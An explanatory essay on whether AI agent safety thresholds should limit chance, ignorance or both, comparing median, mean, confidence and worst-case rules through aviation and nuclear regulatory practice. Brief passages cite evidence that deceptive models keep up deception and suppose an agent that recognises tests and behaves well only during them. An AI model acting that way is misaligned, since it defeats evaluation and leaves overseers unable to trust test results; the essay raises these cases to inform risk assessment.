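# Should AI safety thresholds limit chance, ignorance, or both?

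## Chance, ignorance and the four kinds of limit

A safety threshold is a stated limit on risk that, once crossed, forbids an action or requires a safeguard. Engineers have used such limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites that target as part of an attempt to apply the standards of aviation and nuclear power to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions.

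Applying a limit means comparing it with a system's risk, which has two sources. Chance is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if someone knew the right model of the system and the right value of every number in it. Ignorance is not knowing which model or values are right, and more knowledge could reduce it. There are four main views on which of these a threshold should count, and the same system can pass under one and fail under another.

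### A die and an AI agent

When a player rolls a fair die with a star on one of its six faces, the probability of a star is 1/6, and no amount of study will tell the player whether the next roll will show it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) makes the die harder to judge by letting the player see only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three could carry anything. The roll is still a matter of chance, but the player is also ignorant of what the hidden faces carry and could end that ignorance by turning the die over.

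Depending on those hidden faces, the true probability of a star lies anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A player who has to name one number might reasonably pick 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. Suppose a house rule forbids rolling when the probability of a star exceeds one half, but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the player's estimate or to the worst case. The roll is allowed if the limit applies to the estimate of 1/3, and forbidden if it applies to the worst case of 4/6.

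Risk analysts usually call chance "aleatory" uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates both with a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Experiments can establish how often it does so, but not whether it will do so on a given day. An owner who wants fewer false alarms needs a better detector, because a better estimate of the false alarm rate does not lower it. The National Academies also caution that research meant to reduce uncertainty can increase it by uncovering sources that nobody had recognised.

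An AI agent that handles high-stakes tasks, such as changing the control software of a power grid, resembles the detector. Its failure rate is the true probability that a task ends in serious harm. Even if everyone knew this rate to be 1 in 100,000, chance would still leave them uncertain whether today's task will go wrong. In practice there is also ignorance, because nobody knows the failure rate.

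*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides ignorance into three kinds, which also apply to the agent. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number inside an agreed model. For example, the testers saw only two failures, which is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Model uncertainty is doubt about the model itself. The agent may make independent slips, or it may fail every time it meets a certain kind of instruction that the testers never tried. Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the assessment leaves out, such as a type of harm that nobody thought to list.

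Lohn judges that ignorance, not randomness, dominates the risk of catastrophe from AI. In Lohn's example, which mixes the two, experts have evidence that models which behave deceptively keep up the deception 85% of the time, but they don't know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond. The judgement seems right for catastrophes without precedent. It is less obviously right for an agent that has already done millions of similar tasks, because that record can considerably narrow the estimate of its failure rate.

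Researchers also dispute whether the division is real. *The Treatment of Model Uncertainties under the Presence of Parametric Uncertainty Sources* (Ahn and Yang, 2002) reports that most practitioners regard all uncertainty as ultimately a lack of knowledge and separate the two kinds for convenience. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine-learning researchers have conflated several distinct concepts under the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

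### A probability over a frequency

The standard way to express chance and ignorance together comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began by distinguishing two things that people call probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a numerical measure of a state of knowledge.

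Kaplan and Garrick used the example of a coin. A person can give one number for the probability of heads on the next toss. But if asked what fraction of the next 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the same person does not know, and can only answer with a curve that spreads probability over the possible fractions. Kaplan and Garrick called this curve a "probability of frequency". Its width shows the person's ignorance, and each frequency along it describes chance.

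The curve contains the single number. To recover the probability of heads on the next toss, multiply each possible frequency by its probability and add up the results:

P = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

A single overall probability can't be separated back into chance and ignorance. Compare a coin that everyone knows to be fair with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both coins. Over 10,000 tosses, the fair coin will land heads about 5,000 times, while the trick coin will land heads either every time or never.

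Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later explained when to use each form of statement. A frequency alone suits a situation that repeats, and a probability alone suits a single attempt, such as a mission to Mars. A probability of frequency suits a situation that repeats, or that an analyst can imagine repeating, when nobody has yet run the trials. An AI agent awaiting approval fits this last description well.

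The curve shows how precisely a failure rate is known, which a point estimate does not. In real data listed in the NRC lecture, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. The estimated failure rates are similar, at about 0.4% and 0.3%. But three failures would be unsurprising even if the valves' true rate were half or double the estimate, whereas 214 failures determine the generators' rate to within about 15%.

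Such figures feed into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequencies and consequences of accidents from models of how a system can fail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) say the method answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The analyst starts with a disturbance, traces which safeguards could then work or fail, and works out the resulting level of damage. Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity 0.05 times a year on average, and its backup power fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions. The reactor then loses both 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, times a year. That averages out to once in 20,000 years, but the loss could happen in any year. Siu and colleagues note that for very rare events the average time between occurrences is a theoretical concept,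 useful for calculating the probability of an accident within a given period.

The multiplication expresses chance. There is also ignorance, because nobody knows the 0.05 or the 1 in 1,000 exactly, or can be sure that the list of accidents is complete. According to NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, modern PRAs therefore include a fourth question, how confident the analysts are in their answers to the other three. The analysts often express that confidence in percentiles. If the 95th percentile of an accident frequency is 0.0001 a year, they are 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher.

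Kaplan and Garrick held that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, and that reducing a family of curves to one figure loses a great deal of information. They also denied that any risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation from the costs and benefits that come with it. But a regulator or company with a threshold still needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose which feature of the curves to compare with the limit.

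### One limit, two cases

Suppose the limit for an AI agent is one serious harm per 10,000 high-stakes tasks. The assessors have narrowed the possibilities to two models of the agent. The agent causes serious harm on 1 task in 100,000 if the benign model is right, and on 1 task in 100 if the dangerous model is right. A real assessment would spread its weight over many rates, but two are enough to show where the rules give different results. In case A, the evidence justifies 90% weight on the benign model and 10% on the dangerous one. In case B, the weights are 99% and 1%.

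The limit can be applied in four ways. The first limits chance alone, by applying the limit to the failure rate given by the best model and ignoring the other models. The mean rule limits the average failure rate across all models, weighted by their probabilities, so that both chance and ignorance count. The worst-credible-model rule requires the failure rate to be within the limit under every model the evidence leaves credible, even those with little weight. The confidence rule requires the failure rate to be below the limit with a stated confidence, here 95%.

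Most of the figures can be read straight off the weights. The mean takes one line of arithmetic for each case:

Case A: 0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001009

Case B: 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001099

The 95th percentile is the lowest rate that the assessors are at least 95% confident the agent does not exceed. In case A they are only 90% confident in the benign rate, so the 95th percentile is the dangerous rate. In case B they are 99% confident in the benign rate, so the 95th percentile is the benign rate. In both cases the median, the rate with half the weight on either side, equals the best model's rate.

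| Figure compared with the limit of 0.0001 | Position that uses it | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (here also the best model's rate) | Limit chance alone | 0.00001: pass | 0.00001: pass |
| Mean | Mean rule | about 0.001: fail | about 0.00011: fail |
| 95th percentile | Confidence rule | 0.01: fail | 0.00001: pass |
| Worst credible value | Worst-credible-model rule | 0.01: fail | 0.01: fail |

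A limit on chance alone lets the agent through in both cases, with a factor of ten to spare. The worst-credible-model rule stops it in both, and by the same margin, because the move from 10% to 1% on the dangerous model leaves the worst value where it was. (This assumes that a model with 1% weight still counts as credible.)

In case B, the agent easily passes the confidence rule but fails the mean rule by about 10%, which may surprise a reader who takes "95% confidence" to be the cautious choice. The confidence rule allows up to 5% weight on failure rates above the limit, however far above. If the dangerous model gave a failure rate of 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the 95th percentile would still be 0.00001, but the mean would rise about fiftyfold, to 0.005. Even with the original figures, the dangerous model contributes roughly nine-tenths of the mean with only 1% of the weight.

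The confidence rule is sometimes stricter than the mean rule. If the assessors give 80% weight to the benign rate and 20% to a rate of 2 in 10,000, just above the limit, the mean is 0.000048 and the agent passes the mean rule. It fails the confidence rule because the assessors have only 80% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. The mean rule is stricter when a small weight falls on a very bad rate, rather than a large weight on a slightly bad one.

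The mean does not show how much of the risk comes from ignorance. An agent known to fail on 1.1 tasks in 10,000 has the same mean as the agent in case B, but only the agent in case B has a 99% chance of being ten times safer than the limit requires. Ahn and Yang warned that once an analyst has combined both kinds of uncertainty in a single distribution, nobody can separate the contribution of each.

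Testing shows the difference between chance and ignorance because it changes the weights given to the agent's possible rates of harm, but not the agent itself. Kaplan gives the example of a trial in which none of 100 mice falls ill. The experimenter can rule out a high rate of illness, but would need thousands of mice to estimate a very low one. Similarly, 100 test tasks without harm are weaker evidence of the agent's safety than they sound, because an agent with the dangerous rate of 1 in 100 would complete them all without harm 37% of the time.

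Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the exact effect. Starting from case A, after n harmless test tasks the weight on the dangerous model is

w = 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ)

After 75 harmless tasks, w drops just below 5% and the agent passes the confidence rule. After 239, w reaches 1%, which is case B, and after 250 the agent passes the mean rule. These counts assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both, which are strong assumptions about an AI system. A serious harm would also change the weights much more than a harmless task does. If one occurred on the next test task after case B, the weight on the dangerous model would rise from 1% to 91%.

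Under the worst-credible-model rule, the number of tests also depends on when a model stops being credible, which somebody has to decide because w shrinks but never reaches zero. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) do this for machine-learning classifiers by dropping every model whose likelihood is below a chosen fraction of the best model's. The user still has to choose that fraction.

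## Limiting chance alone

A limit on chance alone applies only to the best model's failure rate, so no one has to decide how much weight a model needs to stay credible. Engineers deal with doubts about that model separately, through safety margins, backups, inspections and judgement. Civil aviation's rule comes closest to this approach, though it departs from it in places.

### Why keep ignorance out of the number

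Engineers can check a failure rate against experience. If they expect a pump to fail once in 100,000 hours and an airline's pumps fail ten times as often, the maintenance records will show that the estimate was wrong. An average over models is harder to check. In case A the mean is about 1 serious harm in 1,000 tasks, but neither model gives that rate, so the agent's record will end up far from the mean whichever model is right. A defender of the mean could reply that it can be checked across many agents with similar evidence, since about one in ten should turn out to be dangerous. But that would take a long series of comparable agents, and successive AI models are probably not comparable enough.

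A failure rate taken from the best model also depends less on an assessor's prior, which is the weight they give each model before seeing the evidence. Suppose two assessors see the same test results, but one ends up with 10% weight on the dangerous model and the other with 0.5%. Their means are about 0.001 and 0.00006, so under the mean rule one would stop the agent and the other would approve it, even though their medians are the same. Picking the best model also takes judgement, but the assessors only have to agree on which model is likelier, not by how much.

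*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a political argument that supports the same conclusion. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies are setting their own risk tolerances by appealing to speculative existential risks and unverifiable claims. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, because people routinely accept that much risk in daily life. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. A limit on frequency suits that division of labour better than a limit on the mean, because the mean depends on how much weight the experts give the dangerous model, which is their own judgement.

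A mixed number also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from chance and how much from ignorance. A backup reduces the harm from chance failures, while more testing reduces ignorance, and a regulator who sees only the mean cannot tell which to ask for. The UK nuclear industry has faced a version of this problem. In the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), nuclear operators recommend pessimistic values when checking that a plant can withstand a set of specified faults, but best estimates in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Pessimistic values compound when multiplied together. For example, the estimated dose from a radioactive leak depends on how much material there is, how much of it escapes and how much the plant's cleaning systems remove. If an analyst makes each figure ten times worse than the best estimate, the dose comes out 1,000 times too high.

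The Safety Case Forum warns that such figures can obscure where the highest risks lie. They can also cause harm, for example when an exaggerated accident risk leads to extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation. This objection applies more to crude ways of quantifying ignorance than to the mean rule, which does not combine worst cases.

### One in a billion

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, require that any catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The regulations contain no number, but the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order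 of one in a billion per flight hour, so the FAA may accept a figure up to three times higher.

People often quote the figure as a limit on all catastrophic errors, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does. In the FAA's text it applies to each failure condition separately. British regulators derived it from their work on Concorde. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so the regulators wanted no more than one such accident in ten million hours from the systems of a new design. Analysing every system together to check that total was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

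0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

The guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* gives the same derivation and describes the figure of 100 as an assumption made "arbitrarily".

The FAA averages the probability of a failure condition over flights, not over rival models of how the aircraft might fail, so it is not using the mean rule. It defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, an engineer works out the probability for a typical flight and divides it by the flight's length. For example, a condition with a probability of 2.5 in a billion on a typical flight of 2.5 hours has an average probability of one in a billion per hour.

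To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved. For each catastrophic condition, engineers then trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. They take the parts' failure rates from service records where these exist, and multiply the probabilities, as in a PRA. If a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, and the main system fails once in a million flight hours, the two failures coincide about once in a billion flight hours.

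No airline could observe such a rate directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need over 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers can use experience to check the failure rates of individual parts, but multiplying those rates also requires the failures to be independent, which they cannot confirm from records of single parts. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Engineers must assume that a single failure will happen, however improbable, and design the aircraft to survive it.

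Like that requirement, much of the FAA's other protection against ignorance does not depend on any estimate being right. The FAA's design principles include margins to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". The agency considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so it has specialists check that crews would notice a problem and could deal with it in time. It exempts the failure conditions of escape slides and emergency lighting from the limit because it found that evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

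A design can meet the FAA's probability limit for a catastrophe and still not comply. In one of the FAA's worked examples, seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe, and their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit. But one combination includes a hidden fault with a 4 in 1,000 probability of being present, and the FAA caps such faults at 1 in 1,000. The combination's probability is small only because the estimated rate of the other failure is very low, and the cap prevents the manufacturer from relying on that estimate. The FAA also holds that meeting the probability limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

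Still, the calculation also reflects some ignorance. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are rarely precise, and asks engineers to allow for this "in a conservative way". Engineers therefore account for some of their ignorance by using pessimistic inputs, without assigning it a probability.

### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Software does not fit this calculation. A valve may wear out at a measurable rate, but a programming error is present from the start and can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Backups that run the same program do not help. As one respondent noted in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), a development error can defeat several identical systems at once without any component failing.

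Testing also cannot practically show that a complex system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The FAA notes that such systems can have more states than anyone can identify, or require more tests than anyone can run. Even with random samples of normal use, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, which would take over 340,000 years on a single machine.

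Regulators look instead at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned steps that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The developers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects of an error, the more rigorous the process has to be. Industry standards grade that rigour from Level A down to Level E.

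| Severity | Typical effect | Limit on random failures, per flight hour | Assurance level for development errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D |
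| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

Nobody can convert a level into a rate. Another respondent to the EASA consultation reported stopping many discussions in which people tried to, and called the attempt "theoretically and practically incorrect". EASA explained that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as Level A. It had proposed adding the levels to its guidance as safety objectives alongside the probabilities, but withdrew the proposal after Airbus and others objected. Airbus agreed that the rigour of development should match the severity of the possible failure, but disputed that a level is a safety objective.

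Aviation safety rules set numerical limits for random failures, which are largely due to chance, but not for design errors, which are due to ignorance.

### The same rule for an AI agent

For AI, the counterpart is a limit on the measured rate of harmful behaviour. For example, a developer might give an agent a million test tasks and find that ten end in serious harm. That rate, 1 in 100,000, is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer then handles doubts about the test by other means, such as requiring human approval for the riskiest actions, running a separate monitoring system, or releasing the agent to a few users first.

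Case A could arise if the assessors accept this measured rate but suspect that the agent would behave much worse on real tasks than on test tasks. The dangerous model is the one in which they are right. It does not change the median, so the agent passes in both cases.

A regulator who wants to limit chance alone has to specify the median or the best model's rate, rather than a "best estimate". The Safety Case Forum points out that "best estimate" could refer to the mean, the median or the most common value, and considers the mean the most useful of these. In case A the mean is about 100 times the median, and the agent would fail if the limit applied to the mean.

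The precedent from aviation is also weaker than it appears, because an AI model is software and aviation regulators do not use a failure rate for software. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI in defence and other safety-critical uses should meet established assurance standards like any other system. It is unclear, though, how a large neural network could meet Level A. Developers train such a model instead of writing it from requirements, so they cannot trace each part of its behaviour to a requirement and verify it. The argument that the model is safe therefore depends more on its measured failure rate than the argument for an aircraft does.

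### When a system nobody understands can pass

The main objection is that the rule approves systems the assessors know very little about. The agent would still pass if the weight on the dangerous model rose from 10% to 49%. The limit allows an average of 100 serious harms per million tasks, but at 49% the rule would accept an almost even chance of about 10,000. The rule also gives the developer little reason to find out more, because new evidence could turn a pass into a fail by raising the weight above 50%, while cutting it from 49% to 1% would not change the result.

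Defenders reply that the limit was never meant to cover ignorance, and that margins and staged release do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI thresholds include margins of safety for uncertainty in the risk estimates. Suppose the regulator requires the measured rate to be at most a tenth of the limit, and the agent just meets this standard in both cases. The dangerous model's rate is 1,000 times the best model's, so if the dangerous model is right, the margin would have to be at least 1,000 to keep the true rate within the limit. To choose a margin that large, the regulator needs some idea of how wrong the best model could be, which is the judgement about ignorance that the rule left out of the limit.

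Staged release does better in this example. Suppose the developer first allows the agent only 1,000 real tasks and halts the release if any of them ends in serious harm. An agent with the benign rate would pass this stage 99% of the time, and one with the dangerous rate about once in 23,000 attempts. If the tasks run one after another, the developer stops the dangerous agent after one serious harm instead of 10,000. This works only if people notice the harm, the early tasks resemble the later ones, and society can tolerate the first harm.

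These conditions usually hold for a familiar technology that changes in small steps. The FAA lets engineers rely on judgement without a calculation for simple, conventional systems with a good service record, and for complex ones only if the manufacturer can rigorously show that they are similar to a design that already complies. After a small modification, the manufacturer may only need to state that the existing safety assessment still applies. For new systems without adequate data, the FAA asks for extra caution at first, which the manufacturer can relax as service data come in, for example by inspecting a part less often. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft systems have remained acceptably safe in service. That record supports using the figures alongside the FAA's other safeguards, but doesn't show that they would work alone.

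An AI agent that can do things its predecessors could not has no track record. Raman and colleagues observe that risk estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may give only a very broad range. That is a good reason to distrust a single number that combines chance and ignorance, but it also leaves no basis for choosing a safety margin. A margin also assumes that a somewhat wrong picture of the system makes the outcome only somewhat worse. The Safety Case Forum describes an exception, which it calls a cliff edge. A radioactive liquid that is slightly more active than expected gives a slightly higher dose, but one active enough to heat itself can cause accidents that the analysis left out. Similarly, if an agent learned to recognise tests and behaved well only during them, even a tenfold better test result would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Staged release might still expose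 such an agent in time, unless it also behaved well through the early stages or its first serious harm was already very large, such as a long blackout across a whole region.

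## Limiting the average over both

The mean rule averages risk across all the models, weighting each by how likely it is, so the result includes a judgement about how wrong the best model could be. American regulators have used versions of this rule for nuclear reactors, nuclear waste and rocket launches.

### Why one number can be enough

The argument for limiting the average comes from Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, people should express their ignorance as probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose each task the agent completes produces one unit of benefit and each serious harm does 10,000 units of damage. Benefit and damage are then equal at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who accepted those values would set the limit there.

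Take case B, with 1% weight on the dangerous model. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent produces a net gain of 9,000 units if the benign model is right and a net loss of 990,000 if the dangerous one is. The expected result is a small loss:

0.99 × 9,000 − 0.01 × 990,000 = −990

The regulator can reach the same answer from the mean failure rate, without referring to the two models. At 0.0001099 per task, the regulator should expect 1.099 serious harms in 10,000 tasks, a loss of 10,990 units against a benefit of 10,000. An agent known to fail at that rate would have the same expected result. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore treat the two agents alike, but someone who thinks harm from ignorance is worse than an equal chance of harm would not.

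Ignorance usually raises the mean, because a failure rate that is already low can't be much lower but could be far higher. Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 100,000, and assessors move a quarter of the weight to a rate 1,000 times lower and another quarter to a rate 1,000 times higher. The mean rises to about 0.0025, which is 250 times the best estimate. Over 100,000 tasks, the lower rate would prevent at most one harm, while the higher rate would add 999. If the assessors instead split the weight evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in 100,000, the mean doesn't change. So the mean rule responds to ignorance only when the rate could be further above the best estimate than below it.

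The argument also holds only if the decision has to be made now. In case B, a perfect test would let the developer use the agent if it is benign and drop it if it is dangerous, for an expected gain of 0.99 × 9,000, or 8,910 units, compared with zero for dropping it untested. Testing the agent already known to fail on 1.099 tasks in 10,000 would gain nothing. The mean is therefore enough to decide whether to approve an agent today, but someone deciding whether to pay for more testing needs to see the whole curve. This partly answers the complaint that a mixed number doesn't show how much of the risk is ignorance, because the regulator can apply the limit to the mean and still ask for the curve.

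### The nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulators came to use the mean through the political question of how safe a reactor has to be. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical safety goals. It proposed a trial set the following year. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, each of the committee's limits on accidents and deaths had two numerical levels, an upper one that no plant could exceed and a lower one to aim for.

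The committee counted delayed cancer deaths at their calculated number, as an expected-value rule would. It noted that pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

When counting early deaths, the committee gave large accidents extra weight to encourage designs that avoid catastrophes. It raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, its "risk aversion coefficient", so one accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. A regulator who especially fears large accidents can still use the mean rule by weighting the harms first and then averaging them.

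The committee also thought it would be hard to show with very high confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures complicate the analysis. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often melted fuel leads to a large release of radioactive material, so that safety would not depend only on preventing the melt.

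The Commission's final goals, adopted in 1986, define an acceptable risk from a nuclear plant as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces, according to NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The 1986 policy statement calls for mean estimates when checking a plant against these goals, on the grounds that means are customary in cost-benefit analysis and are the correct figures for comparing death rates. The death rate from ordinary accidents is already an average, since it divides all the deaths by the whole population, including both careful and careless people. Comparing it with a plant's median or 95th percentile would mix different kinds of statistics. The Commission added that using means did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind them.

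### Small changes to a reactor

The 2018 document, usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, translates the goals into limits for everyday decisions. It applies when a reactor's operator wants to make a change to something its licence covers, such as testing certain valves less often. The operator uses a PRA to estimate how the change would affect the frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats, and the frequency of a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away.

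| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
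| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC compares these limits with means, "because of the way the acceptance guidelines … were developed". One practical advantage of means is that an operator can estimate the mean frequency of core damage from fires, floods and earthquakes separately, then add the results to get the plant's total. Percentiles cannot be added like this. If each of ten hazards independently has a 4% chance of being far worse than estimated, each would pass a 95% confidence rule alone, but there is a 34% chance that at least one is far worse. An operator could pass such a rule by dividing one large risk into several small ones.

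NRC staff do not apply the limits mechanically. The guide describes the lines between the bands as "intentionally blurry", because a PRA only approximates a plant and rests on imperfect knowledge. The closer a result comes to a line, the more detail the operator has to provide. Like the FAA, the NRC also has requirements that do not depend on the estimate. A change has to preserve safety margins and several layers of protection, and the operator has to monitor the results.

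A rule the agency proposed in July 2026 would keep the totals in the table. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the rule would let operators make some changes without prior approval if the increase in core damage frequency is below 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. It would also sort the events that can start an accident by the upper 95% bound on their frequency, so the agency does not use the mean for every purpose.

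### How much ignorance the mean takes in

A full Bayesian average would cover every model and every unknown number. The mean in Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers less, because the NRC treats the guide's three kinds of uncertainty differently.

The mean fully includes parameter uncertainty. The analyst gives each unknown number, such as a pump's failure rate, a probability distribution that expresses a degree of belief about its value. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from every distribution and calculates the resulting accident frequency. The NRC compares the mean of these frequencies with the limit. The agency considers this part of the analysis "fairly mature".

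The average includes model uncertainty only where the analyst has represented it explicitly. Sometimes there are a few well-developed rival models, and the analyst can give each a weight, as in cases A and B. More often, a different model would require a different PRA. Experts disagree, for example, about how to model operators' behaviour and how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts usually adopt one model, preferably one the industry widely accepts, and then check whether a reasonable alternative would change the decision.

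Under the industry standard that the NRC endorses, an alternative assumption is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's. The NRC does not want an exhaustive search for alternatives. If a reasonable alternative would push the result over the limit, the operator must either explain why the alternative does not apply or offer extra safeguards or monitoring.

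The mean excludes completeness uncertainty, because nobody can calculate the size of a risk that the analysis omits. The NRC's example is the influence of an organisation's performance on safety, for which no method exists. The operator can extend the analysis, accept a stricter limit or argue that the missing risks are too small to matter. A neater solution is to design the change so that it does not affect the parts of the plant that the PRA omits. The companion guide, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), adds a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

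Whether this practice would catch the dangerous model in case A depends on how the assessors classify it. If they give it 10% weight as an explicit rival, the agent fails. If they treat it as a speculative alternative that most experts do not accept, they could leave it out of the average without having to test it separately, and the agent would pass at 1 in 100,000. A regulator who copied the nuclear rule for AI would have to say who decides which models enter the average.

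### What averaging does to a skewed estimate

In a PRA, the analyst usually spreads the weight over a continuous range of failure rates rather than over two models, often using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a rate that the analyst knows only to within some factor, because it makes a value ten times too high as likely as one ten times too low.

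Consider a backup pump that fails to start with a median probability of 1 in 10,000. The analyst is 95% confident that the true probability is below 1 in 1,000, ten times the median. The width of a lognormal distribution is its σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

For any lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ² ÷ 2), where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) to the power x. Here that gives

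mean ÷ median = exp(1.40² ÷ 2) = 2.7

The mean is therefore about 2.7 in 10,000. It lies near the 76th percentile, so the analyst believes the pump's true rate is probably lower than the mean. About 40% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the possible rates.

The gap grows when a plant has two identical pumps and an accident requires both to fail. An analyst might square the mean and get a probability of about 1 in 14 million. This is wrong even if nothing physically links the two pumps, because they share the same unknown rate. If the first pump fails, that is evidence that the rate is high, which makes the second failure more likely. To get the right answer, the analyst has to square each possible rate first and then average the squares:

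average of the squares ÷ square of the average = exp(σ²) = 7.1

The joint probability is then about 1 in 2 million. The NRC calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. The agency lets analysts skip the correction only if they can show that it would not affect the decision, for example because few of the important accidents involve several parts with the same unknown failure rate. The effect would disappear if analysts knew the pumps' failure rate exactly, so their ignorance adds to the probability of an accident here. A calculation based on the best estimate of the rate would miss this increase.

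As the analyst's ignorance increases, the mean moves to higher percentiles. It reaches the 95th when σ is twice 1.645, or 3.29. The 95th percentile is then exp(1.645 × 3.29), or about 224, times the median. When the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median is higher than that, a limit on the mean is stricter than the same limit at 95% confidence. If the ratio is 1,000, the mean is almost seven times the 95th percentile.

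When the distribution is this wide, the mean depends heavily on the shape of a tail that no data support. If the median is one failure in a million tasks and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, about four-fifths of the lognormal mean comes from failure probabilities above 1, which are impossible. The analyst would have to cut off the tail or choose another distribution, and the mean would depend on that choice. A factor of ten between the median and the 95th percentile does not cause this problem, but a factor of 1,000 may be closer to assessors' actual uncertainty about a new kind of AI system.

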